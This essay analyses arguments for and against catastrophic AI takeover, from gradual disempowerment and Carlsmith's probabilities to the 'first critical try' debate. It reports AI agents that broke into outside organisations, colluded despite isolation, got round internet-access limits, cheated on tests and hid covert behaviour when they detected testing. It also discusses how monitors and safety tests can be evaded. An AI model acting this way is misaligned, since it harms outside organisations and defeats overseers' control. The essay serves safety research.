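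Gradual routes to an AI takeover may be less dangerous than sudden ones. *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017) argues that an AI might become good at taking over the world before it becomes good at programming better AIs. Such an AI would have a smaller advantage over people, and its attempt would be more likely to fail. Containment would be more useful against it, and people could see the danger coming. The article therefore suggests that work done far in advance might concentrate on the explosive scenarios, even though they aren't the only ones.

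He also expects many AIs to gain power together in a slower transition. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that a single project could still win, but later wrote that he had "made a big mistake" in the argument. The case for gradual catastrophe is stronger if it doesn't depend on a single winner.

### When institutions no longer need people

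In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever plotted to take it.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons besides elections to keep its population healthy and reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AIs can do all this more cheaply, each institution loses some of its reasons to look after people. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies might come to resemble those oil states that can ignore their citizens.

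Normally, people who lose influence in one place can use their influence elsewhere to get it back. Workers with falling wages, for example, can vote for a different government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture will instead reinforce each other. Companies that earn their money through AI can spend it on lobbying, governments then write rules that favour further automation, and AI-made media persuade people that all is well. Each step is a sensible response to competition, and nobody has to intend the result.

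This argument depends mostly on competition and institutions. An AI that does what its owner wants can still replace a worker, and the owner may have little choice about using it if rivals do. The argument therefore holds even if alignment research succeeds completely.

Sotala's 2018 list contains a similar "gradual takeover", in which people hand over one function after another because it is profitable, until AIs make all the decisions. But if the AIs do exactly what their owners want, a few owners might keep control while everyone else loses it. That would be a political disaster, but it wouldn't be the loss of human control to misaligned AI that the strong case is about. Gradual disempowerment would lead to that loss only if the owners lost control too, perhaps because competition left them no real choices or because they could no longer understand what their companies were doing.

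### Carlsmith's six premises

None of these stories comes with a probability. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* supplies one by dividing the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates to get the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
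|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable price, AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
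| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, the multiplication is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate was about 5%. He raised it to above 10% in May 2022 but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

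He acknowledges that his numbers are uncertain. With low and high guesses for each premise, the overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. To check for this, he regrouped the argument into three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, though he admits that he was already used to his first answer when he chose them.

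Carlsmith lists five common assumptions about takeoff: that it will be fast, that it will be discontinuous, that it will leave one actor far ahead, that an intelligence explosion will drive it, and that a particular system will repeatedly improve itself. He makes none of them in his argument. He disagrees with people who think the danger requires a combination of them, writing that the five assumptions can make an important difference but that "serious risks can arise without them".

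A faster takeoff would mainly raise the probability of premise 5. Carlsmith sees a very large difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the disempowerment of everyone. He thinks people might well prevent such damage from growing into disempowerment, especially if takeoff is slow. A faster takeoff could also raise the probability of premise 4, because there would be less time to learn from early failures. If a very fast takeoff raised premise 5 from 40% to 80% and premise 4 from 65% to 85%, with the other premises unchanged, the overall probability would be about 13%.

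Ruling out a fast takeoff would have the opposite effect, but possibly not a large one, because Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 already allows for both fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it assumes a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, and that premise 5 has a probability of 70% if takeoff is fast and 30% if it is slow. Learning that takeoff would be slow would then lower premise 5 to 30% and the total from 5.1% to about 3.9%. On these numbers, disproving the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model would remove about a quarter of the risk.

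Having no single leader could even increase the risk. Carlsmith argues that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless or overconfident. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Like Garfinkel, Carlsmith also thinks that many AIs could disempower people without any one of them ruling the world.

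### Would the AIs have dangerous goals?

Katja Grace (2022) collected about fifteen objections to arguments like these in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She first questions whether advanced AIs will pursue goals as single-mindedly as the arguments require. An AI might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts as a good manager would but doesn't look for every conceivable way to raise profits. Another might keep a house tidy through a huge collection of reflexes, none of which could lead it to seek power.

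Grace thinks the market may favour AIs that pursue their goals less relentlessly. If relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal leads to catastrophe when an AI is very powerful, it should cause smaller annoyances when the AI is weaker, and customers won't pay for AIs that annoy them. She accepts that companies would still make their AIs more single-minded than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people.

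In one version of this objection, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That looked more plausible in 2022 than it does now that companies use agents to write and run software. But an agent can finish a long programming job without having goals beyond it, so the rest of the objection is still somewhat plausible.

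It counts against Carlsmith's argument and Christiano's second scenario, both of which need systems that make plans to gain power. (Carlsmith allows for this. He gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because planning and an understanding of power might not be very useful for the work people want done.) It hardly affects Christiano's first scenario, because a police AI that suppresses complaints only has to be good at reducing complaints and doesn't need a plan to gain power.

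Grace also doubts whether an AI's goals would be wrong enough to matter. People differ in their values, and one person's values might change with another year of reflection, so an AI's values don't have to match anyone's perfectly. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and a philosopher listing human values may forget boredom. An AI trained on many photographs almost never generates a face without a nose, and one trained on many examples of what people value might likewise make only small mistakes.

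But a generated face only has to look right, while Christiano fears AI whose results only look right, like the excellent statistics his police force produces. Grace also makes an exception for systems that understand their training and pretend to have the intended values, because their real values could be almost anything. Her comparison is a reason to think that AI can learn human values, but it is much weaker evidence that training for good-looking results will teach them.

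Grace also doubts that many goals make world domination worth the effort. She would like some good romance, for example, but doesn't think taking over the universe is the best way to find it. Taking over might be easier for an AI, but it would have to be vastly easier before it became the obvious choice. This is a fair criticism of arguments that assume an AI will seize power just because power would help it. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to Christiano's influence-seekers, since they can gain influence gradually by doing profitable work, and each step takes almost no effort.

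### Would other AIs and institutions hold them in check?

Even an ambitious AI might not gain much power. Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to society and only a little to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would likewise need many others' help with a project of that size. It would also start without property, votes or a salary, and the money it earned would go to its owners.

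Intelligence also doesn't seem to win every contest. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and Grace cites an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. The AI would face people with their own AI tools, who might be nearly as capable as it is and would be easier to trust.

These are strong objections to the idea that one slightly superhuman system could take over the world, but they are weaker against a large population of AIs that does most of the world's work. Grace herself says that a group of AIs only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but that AIs equal to a million human civilisations probably could, and that in the long run AIs might take power as they become stronger. Restrictions on property and pay also last only as long as people want to keep them and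 can enforce them.

Grace's best argument for the strength of institutions compares AI to corporations. Companies pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power, and can do things that no individual could. If you replace "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument for catastrophe, nearly every step still works, yet few people expect corporations to end human control of the future. Anyone who thinks AI would do so has to explain how it differs from corporations.

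Carlsmith partly explains this in a footnote, which says that companies still depend on human abilities and human values in ways that a fully automated company would not. Employees can leak documents or refuse orders, and their own families suffer if the company pollutes the local water. *Gradual Disempowerment* in effect describes what happens when that dependence ends. The comparison is therefore much less reassuring about companies with no staff than about companies that use AI to help their staff.

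Perhaps other AIs could take over from people in suppressing influence-seeking systems. Christiano calls such attempts "immune systems", and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. Once AIs are more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to consist largely of AIs. If developers train those AIs with the same methods, some of them may seek influence too. Several independent AIs with different flaws could still catch each other's misbehaviour. But people can rely on this only if at least some of the AIs are on their side, and alignment research aims to produce such AIs.

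### Would AI spread too slowly to take control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect people to stay in charge because they expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products. Laboratories can invent quickly, but hospitals, banks and courts adopt new technology only as fast as they can change their habits, rules and staff. Factory owners, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

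Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how capable an AI is from how much power it has. People decide what a system may do, and they can audit it, monitor it and limit its access. An AI would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one. A system that took its instructions far too literally would fail long before it controlled anything that mattered. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

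This is a serious challenge to any scenario that depends on speed, but Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, already assumes that AI spreads through society one job at a time. If that takes fifty years, the danger comes later and people have longer to respond. The danger disappears only if people stop handing over control or keep the ability to take it back. In Christiano's scenario, countries that slow down fall behind, which is a reason to doubt that people would stop voluntarily.

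Reliability in minor jobs may also be poor evidence about major ones. A careless or over-literal system would fail the early tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but an influence-seeking one would try to pass them. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees who are cleverer than people and work in a laboratory for food and entertainment. When a pandemic breaks out and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine, people will want to use them, and so will politicians who want to win elections and companies that are losing to their rivals. Each success makes it harder to refuse the next request for their help, but shows little about what the chimpanzees would do if they had the chance to take over.

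Carlsmith agrees that none of this is inevitable. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, yet regulation, legal liability and the market have mostly prevented a race to the bottom on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect the same for AI. Their view is most convincing for hospitals and power stations, where regulators already insist on evidence, and less convincing for AI companies' own research, where the developer is also the customer and can adopt a new system as soon as it works.

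### Alignment or politics?

If alignment research succeeded and every AI pursued exactly the goals its developers intended, only some of these arguments would still support their conclusion.

| Argument | What would happen if every AI did as its developers intended? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's measurable goals | AIs would serve their developers' real aims, but a developer who wanted only profit could still harm everyone else | Alignment research and regulation |
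| Christiano's influence-seekers | No system would be seeking influence for itself | Alignment research |
| Sotala's takeovers by force | Only people who wanted a catastrophe, such as terrorists, could cause one | Alignment research, with security against misuse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition would still push people out of work, government and culture | Political reform |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Premise 4 would fail, because no system would seek power against its developers' wishes | Alignment research, with rules for reckless developers |

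Gradual disempowerment is therefore a poor argument for the strong case. Successful alignment could even speed up disempowerment, because employers have more reason to replace people with a system that reliably does what it is told. Alignment might help indirectly if people used trustworthy AIs to understand what was happening to them and organise against it, but they would still need the political power to act on the AIs' advice.

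The other arguments support alignment research, and none of them requires a fast takeoff or a lone winner. It is harder to say how strongly they support it. If better methods halved the probability of Carlsmith's premise 3, his total would fall from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Regulation that halved the probability of premise 4, or emergency plans that halved that of premise 5, would have the same effect. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which of these is easiest to achieve, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves that question out of his report.

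## Would gradual progress let people correct misalignment in time?

Most of the gradual routes to losing control leave years between the first signs of trouble and irreversible damage. Critics of the strong case expect people to correct misalignment in that time. If weaker systems fail visibly and developers learn from each failure, only an abrupt takeoff would be dangerous, and the strong case would need the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model after all.

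### Learning from weaker systems

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has put this argument about as strongly as anyone. He accepts that AI will become smarter than people, but he doubts that any individual AI will be able to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. His reasons for optimism fit together like this:

1. An explosive takeoff would turn one company's experiment into something able to take over the world, and any mistake in its goals would become permanent. Without the explosion, control passes to AIs gradually and through many systems, and no single one of them is critical.
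2. Present training methods already work fairly well. After dozens of hours of testing GPT-4, Barnett judged it more ethical and law-abiding than a large share of people, even in odd thought experiments that it almost certainly hadn't met in training.
3. Checking work is usually easier than doing it. People should therefore be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than themselves is behaving badly, and train it accordingly. That AI can then help them to check the next one.
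4. Governments will react. Barnett finds it hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, so he expects strong rules on AI even if nobody campaigns for them.

Barnett adds that AIs with the wrong goals would probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead of rebelling. AIs could still end up controlling nearly everything this way. He would mind that less than most people, because he thinks such AIs would probably be conscious and might matter morally as much as humans. Anyone who does mind has to rely on the four numbered points.

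The fourth point looks the weakest, because many people think governments regulate some technologies too lightly, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. The argument depends mostly on the third point, because it is supposed to apply at every level of capability.

Even if all four points hold, someone still has to notice the faults and work out how to fix them, which is alignment research. Trial and error therefore undermines the strong case only if companies would do enough of this research anyway while making products that people want to buy.

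### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, that gradual progress would not let people correct misalignment in time. In their view, developers can watch a system fail and try again only while no system is able to take over the world. So methods tested only on AIs too weak to take over must still work on the first AI that could. MIRI's essay *The Problem* calls this the "first critical try", and adds that many of the relevant faults don't appear in systems weak enough to be safe.

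Rob Bensinger, who works with MIRI, gives an analogy in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A ruler believes that his general can never stage a coup, because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is big enough for a coup to succeed, and tests of the general before that day reveal little about what he will do after it. Reading the general's mind wouldn't settle the matter either. If the ruler caught him wondering whether a coup would work yet, and somehow trained him to stop, the training would still have to hold once a coup could work.

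In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". In her view, the one-shot claim assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn much from them, which would be true only if there were a radical discontinuity.

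Max Harms answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) with the example of an asteroid that astronomers have only just spotted. Humanity gets only one attempt to deflect it because a miss would kill everyone, whatever engineers learned from earlier spacecraft. Harms agrees that a long, slow period of working with weaker AIs would improve people's skill at alignment, but he regards it as practice at a related and probably easier task.

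In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier stood by a narrower version of her claim. She pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario gains a completely new ability and desire to escape overnight, and can take over the world within months. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar complaint in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp line between superintelligent AI and weaker AI, so that an AI is either too weak to help much with alignment or already too dangerous to trust.

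Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they need such a line. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call threshold effects in machine intelligence their best guess, but "ultimately just a guess", and say their concerns don't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. They deliberately wrote the scenario around AIs not far beyond human level.

MacAskill thinks the book skips the period between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He considers this period crucial because people could then put vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment and would see much more clearly what the first superintelligences will be like. In his picture, people align an AI slightly below human level, then work with that AI to align the next, more capable one, and so on, so nobody has to align a strong superintelligence directly. He calls it misguided to dismiss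 a gradual ramp-up on the grounds that there is only one critical try.

Bensinger replies that the extra time would help about as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He compares a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He worries more about how companies behave. For years people debated whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of a sealed computer, and then companies connected their best models to the internet as fast as they could.

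He also read MacAskill as wanting companies to race ahead, a reading MacAskill rejected in a response. MacAskill puts the risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, wants governments to have the option of slowing development, and favours a "kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many partial remedies at once. He asks how anyone can be confident that all of them together, with help from AI and some extra time, would make no real difference. The two men disagree about whether alignment research is enough, but neither thinks that gradual progress makes it unimportant.

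### A threshold without a jump

The claim that there will be a critical try requires only a threshold past which a system could take over. Even if the general's army never jumps in size, there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, so Collier's inference fails. Continuous progress gives developers many chances to practise, but only on systems that couldn't have taken over.

Barnett's gradual transition, like Christiano's scenarios, includes a point after which people can no longer take back control. Any faults the AIs share by then become permanent.

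How fast AI advances is a separate question from whether people could recover from a failure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises behind the opinions of guests on a popular podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risk is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can't control superintelligence in the long run. The two agree on the present state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagree about both how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

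To conclude that the critical try will probably fail, though, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that alignment methods will stop working between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. A discontinuity would be a good reason to expect that, and Collier has a point that near certainty is much harder to justify without one.

Suppose that a single leap from safely weak to dangerously strong AI has a 50% chance of breaking the alignment methods without anyone noticing. Developers instead cover the same distance in equal steps. The table gives the total chance of an unnoticed failure under three assumptions, all invented for illustration.

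| Number of steps | Halving a step halves its risk | Halving a step quarters its risk | Halving a step quarters its risk, but the threshold itself adds a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% | 39% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 28% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 24% |

If each step's risk is proportional to its size, gradual progress reduces total risk very little, because the small risks add up to nearly the same amount. Gradual progress helps a great deal if halving a step's size cuts its risk by much more than half. But if a real opportunity to take over can itself cause alignment methods to fail, some risk remains however small the steps are.

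That last kind of risk is hard to estimate. Harms suggests that a weak AI may never think about taking over, because such thoughts would be no use to it. The first dangerous system might then also be the first to scheme seriously. He thinks it could equally turn out to be much like its predecessors, and finds it hard to judge which is more likely. Developers could stage a fake opportunity to take over in the laboratory and see what the AI does. But according to the book's supplement, as quoted in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, using that result to predict what the AI would do with a real opportunity depends on an untested theory of how it thinks.

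One critic of *The Problem* thinks a takeover would look about three times less likely if developers had three years to work with AIs near human level before anyone built an obvious superintelligence. That would lower MIRI's figure from over 90% to about 30%, which is still far too high.

### Can each generation align the next?

Small steps might be disproportionately safe because the overseers improve along with the systems they oversee. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to the book, develops this idea, starting with AIs that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert a year. Developers ask these AIs to build a system trustworthy enough for two-year projects. That system builds one for still harder work, and the process then extends to other fields such as diplomacy, so no AI has to align one vastly smarter than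 itself.

It isn't obvious how an AI could train a successor to do work that it can't do itself, but two methods might help. Many copies of the older AI could work together to grade the work of a single newer one. The older AI could also set problems whose answers it already has, such as forecasting events that have since happened, and hide the answers from its successor.

Both methods are more promising for forecasting than for alignment. A forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, but nobody has an answer key that shows whether a change to an AI's training made it more obedient or just better at evading oversight. One reader of the post observed that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Software can often catch that kind of cheating, but no comparable check exists for a clever but misleading argument about alignment. This is also the main problem with Barnett's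 claim that checking work is easier than doing it. The claim holds for many kinds of work, but alignment research may be an exception.

Researchers at OpenAI tested a simple version of the chain in 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on the judgements of much weaker ones, sometimes with models of intermediate strength in between. The intermediate models helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like alignment. However, the weaker models only supplied labels and did no research, so the experiment is weak evidence about what capable AIs could do as researchers.

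Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails at its first step. They argue that a human-level AI would be as stumped by alignment as people are, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust before the problem was solved. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the work doesn't require an AI smarter than every human genius. A thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher could do an enormous amount of work, and each would only have to behave well on tasks much like those it met in training. The post acknowledges that developers may not be able to build even that first trustworthy researcher, because early systems might already be scheming.

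Recent evidence suggests that AI helps with some parts of research more than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both sets of results. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People still had to intervene in more than half of its successful four- to eight-hour tasks, Help Net Security reported that month in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

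These findings fit Barak's view better than the all-or-nothing one, because an AI can be very useful for engineering while its scientific judgement is still poor. They are less encouraging about whether people could correct misalignment in time, because engineering help speeds up the building of stronger models as well as the study of their faults, and it is easier to confirm that a model has become more capable than that it has become safer.

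### Does a fix remove the fault or hide it?

Trial and error also depends on what developers do after they find a fault. They usually retrain the model and repeat the test. If the model then passes, they may have removed the fault, or the model may still have it despite passing.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes that developers run perhaps half a dozen independent checks, or "bumpers", on each model, and go back and try again whenever one detects misalignment. The post acknowledges that this largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that using the same tests many times creates "selection pressure that undermines those tests". It still presents bumpers as the best available option if progress continues at the expected speed.

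The more often training produces faulty models, the less a passed test shows that a model is sound. Suppose a test catches 90% of faulty models and never fails a sound one, and a company retrains until a model passes. If half the models it trains are faulty, about 9% of those that pass will be faulty too. If 99% are faulty, the figure is 91%. Requiring models to pass six such tests would reduce that 91% to about one in 10,000, if the tests missed faults independently of each other.

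A model that can tell when it is being tested might defeat all six at once. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about explicit rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding effort. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

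The experiment shows that developers can detect covert behaviour in present systems and greatly reduce its measured rate. This supports correction by trial and error, but the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. Its written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and they found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, while its absence increased it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the reduction would survive in a situation the model took to be real.

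The researchers learned this because the model wrote its reasoning in words they could read, an advantage that may not last. *The Problem* warns that if developers reject models for having dangerous-looking thoughts, they may drive those thoughts "underground" and lose the warning signs. Gradual progress gives developers more opportunities to study such signs, but also to train them away by accident.

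### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents took actions that their developers hadn't authorised, some of which affected organisations outside the laboratory. This is close to what the trial-and-error argument predicts, which is that systems too weak to take over will fail visibly while people still have time to respond.

In the largest incident, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged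 over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. They weren't trying to gain power, and people stopped them. But the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The agents had also cooperated despite measures meant to keep them apart, which counts against the hope that copies of an AI will reliably police one another.

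Other failures took longer to come to light. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). A delay of up to three months matters much more if capability doubles every four months than if the next generation is a year away.

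Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No law required these measures, and they delayed both companies in a close race. This is evidence against the assumption that developers will ignore every warning.

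The corrections didn't hold for long. On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access, and the company halted the run and paused most other work with its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

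That decision is the best example so far of the process working as Barnett would hope. Developers found the fault in a test before release and gave up a valuable product because of it. But the fault was of the same general kind as the ones behind the July attack, so two months of effort at one of the best-funded laboratories hadn't eliminated that kind of fault.

There is also little sign that greater capability cures misalignment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Without being asked, the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These figures count only completed attacks, so the increase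 could reflect greater willingness to attack, greater skill, or both, and either would make it harder for people to stay in control.

### Will people heed the warnings?

Gradual progress should produce more warning shots, which are visible but survivable failures that alert people to a larger danger. One reason is that an AI may misjudge its chances and act too early. Warning shots help only if people respond to the larger danger and not just to the immediate failure.

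Garfinkel was reassured by the expectation that AI systems would attempt clumsy deception before skilful deception. But according to *The Problem*, some observers see the clumsy attempts and conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Harms likewise thinks developers have been seeing a steady trickle of warning signs for some time, but none alarming enough to make most developers change course.

The incidents of 2026 had more effect than that. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control the pace of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Governments did less. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he and six technology companies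 signed on 29 September is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026). Barnett's prediction of strong regulation by default may yet come true, but it hadn't by early October.

The failures that prompted these responses had all harmed outsiders or shown up in a test, so companies had commercial reasons to act. OpenAI would have wanted to stop its agents from attacking other companies even if nobody there had worried about losing control of the future. If progress is gradual, ordinary engineering of the kind the modest case calls for may therefore deal with a large share of misalignment.

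The faults that remain could still leave a company in Garfinkel's "unhappy valley", with a product that sells but isn't safe. To find them, people have to look deliberately, using methods that work before the AI has misbehaved. They then have to check that their repairs will hold when the AI has a real opportunity to misbehave. Companies have much less reason to pay for that work, and it is still necessary if takeoff is slow or smooth. A gradual takeoff does give people a series of increasingly capable systems to practise on and time to learn from them. Hardly anyone would get that chance in Yudkowsky's scenario, where takeoff lasts weeks.

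## Does the strong case require that ours is the most influential time in history?

William MacAskill objects that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model places us at the moment that settles the rest of history, which could last billions of years. He finds that too unlikely to believe, regardless of how AI works. His argument could also threaten the strong case for alignment research, because a permanent loss of human control this century would be a turning point for all later history even if takeoff were slow.

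### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000

MacAskill measures a time's influence by the good an altruist could expect to do by spending a fixed amount directly at that time, instead of investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history, but had no way of knowing it, wouldn't count as influential.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he starts with a prior, which is the probability to give a hypothesis before looking at the particular evidence for it. He then asks how far the evidence should raise it:

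1. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until about the time the last stars form. That chance alone gives an expected future of 100 million years, or a million centuries.
2. Later centuries have fewer people still to come, so they have less to influence. MacAskill therefore counts only the first tenth of the million, which leaves 100,000 centuries.
3. If each of these is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in 100,000.
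4. If ours really is the most influential century, it will almost certainly look that way. If it isn't, MacAskill puts the chance that it would still look that way at about 1%. The evidence we have is therefore about 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true.
5. Multiplying the odds by 100 turns 1 to 99,999 into 100 to 99,999, which is a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

The evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000 to raise the probability to 1 in 10. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies them by about 3. The arguments that AI will determine the future are informal, and few outsiders had examined them closely when he wrote.

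He considers the 1% in step 4 conservative. It means only one century in the past 10,000 years looked decisive to the people living in it, but the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might all have looked that way. The ancient Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

An improbable claim can still be easy to believe. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but you should believe it when you see it. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge hypothesis is like the perfectly ordered pack, because bad reasoning could readily explain why we believe it. People notice current events more than distant history, and those who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find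 the danger large.

### Reasoning as a random person

Step 3 relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives. If $m$ people out of $n$ have some property, your prior for having it should be $m/n$. For example, if you live in Scotland, which has 5.4 million people, and you know nothing about how funny you are, your prior for being among its 100 funniest people should be 1 in 54,000.

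*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) applies the assumption to people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Evidence would then have to multiply the odds by about 10 million to make the hypothesis even 10% likely.

MacAskill accepts that some facts about the present support the hypothesis that ours is the most influential time. We live early, on a single planet, and in a time of very fast growth. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce $10^{19}$ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present pace can't last. He considers this the best argument for the hypothesis, but it suggests only that the most influential time falls within the next few thousand years. Based on such considerations, he gave the hypothesis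 an overall probability of 0.1% to 1% in the 2019 post, a range he described as very made-up and unstable.

### Should the prior favour early times?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, objected to the prior in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Extinction and the permanent victory of one set of values can each happen only once, so the probability that a given century is decisive should fall as we look further ahead.

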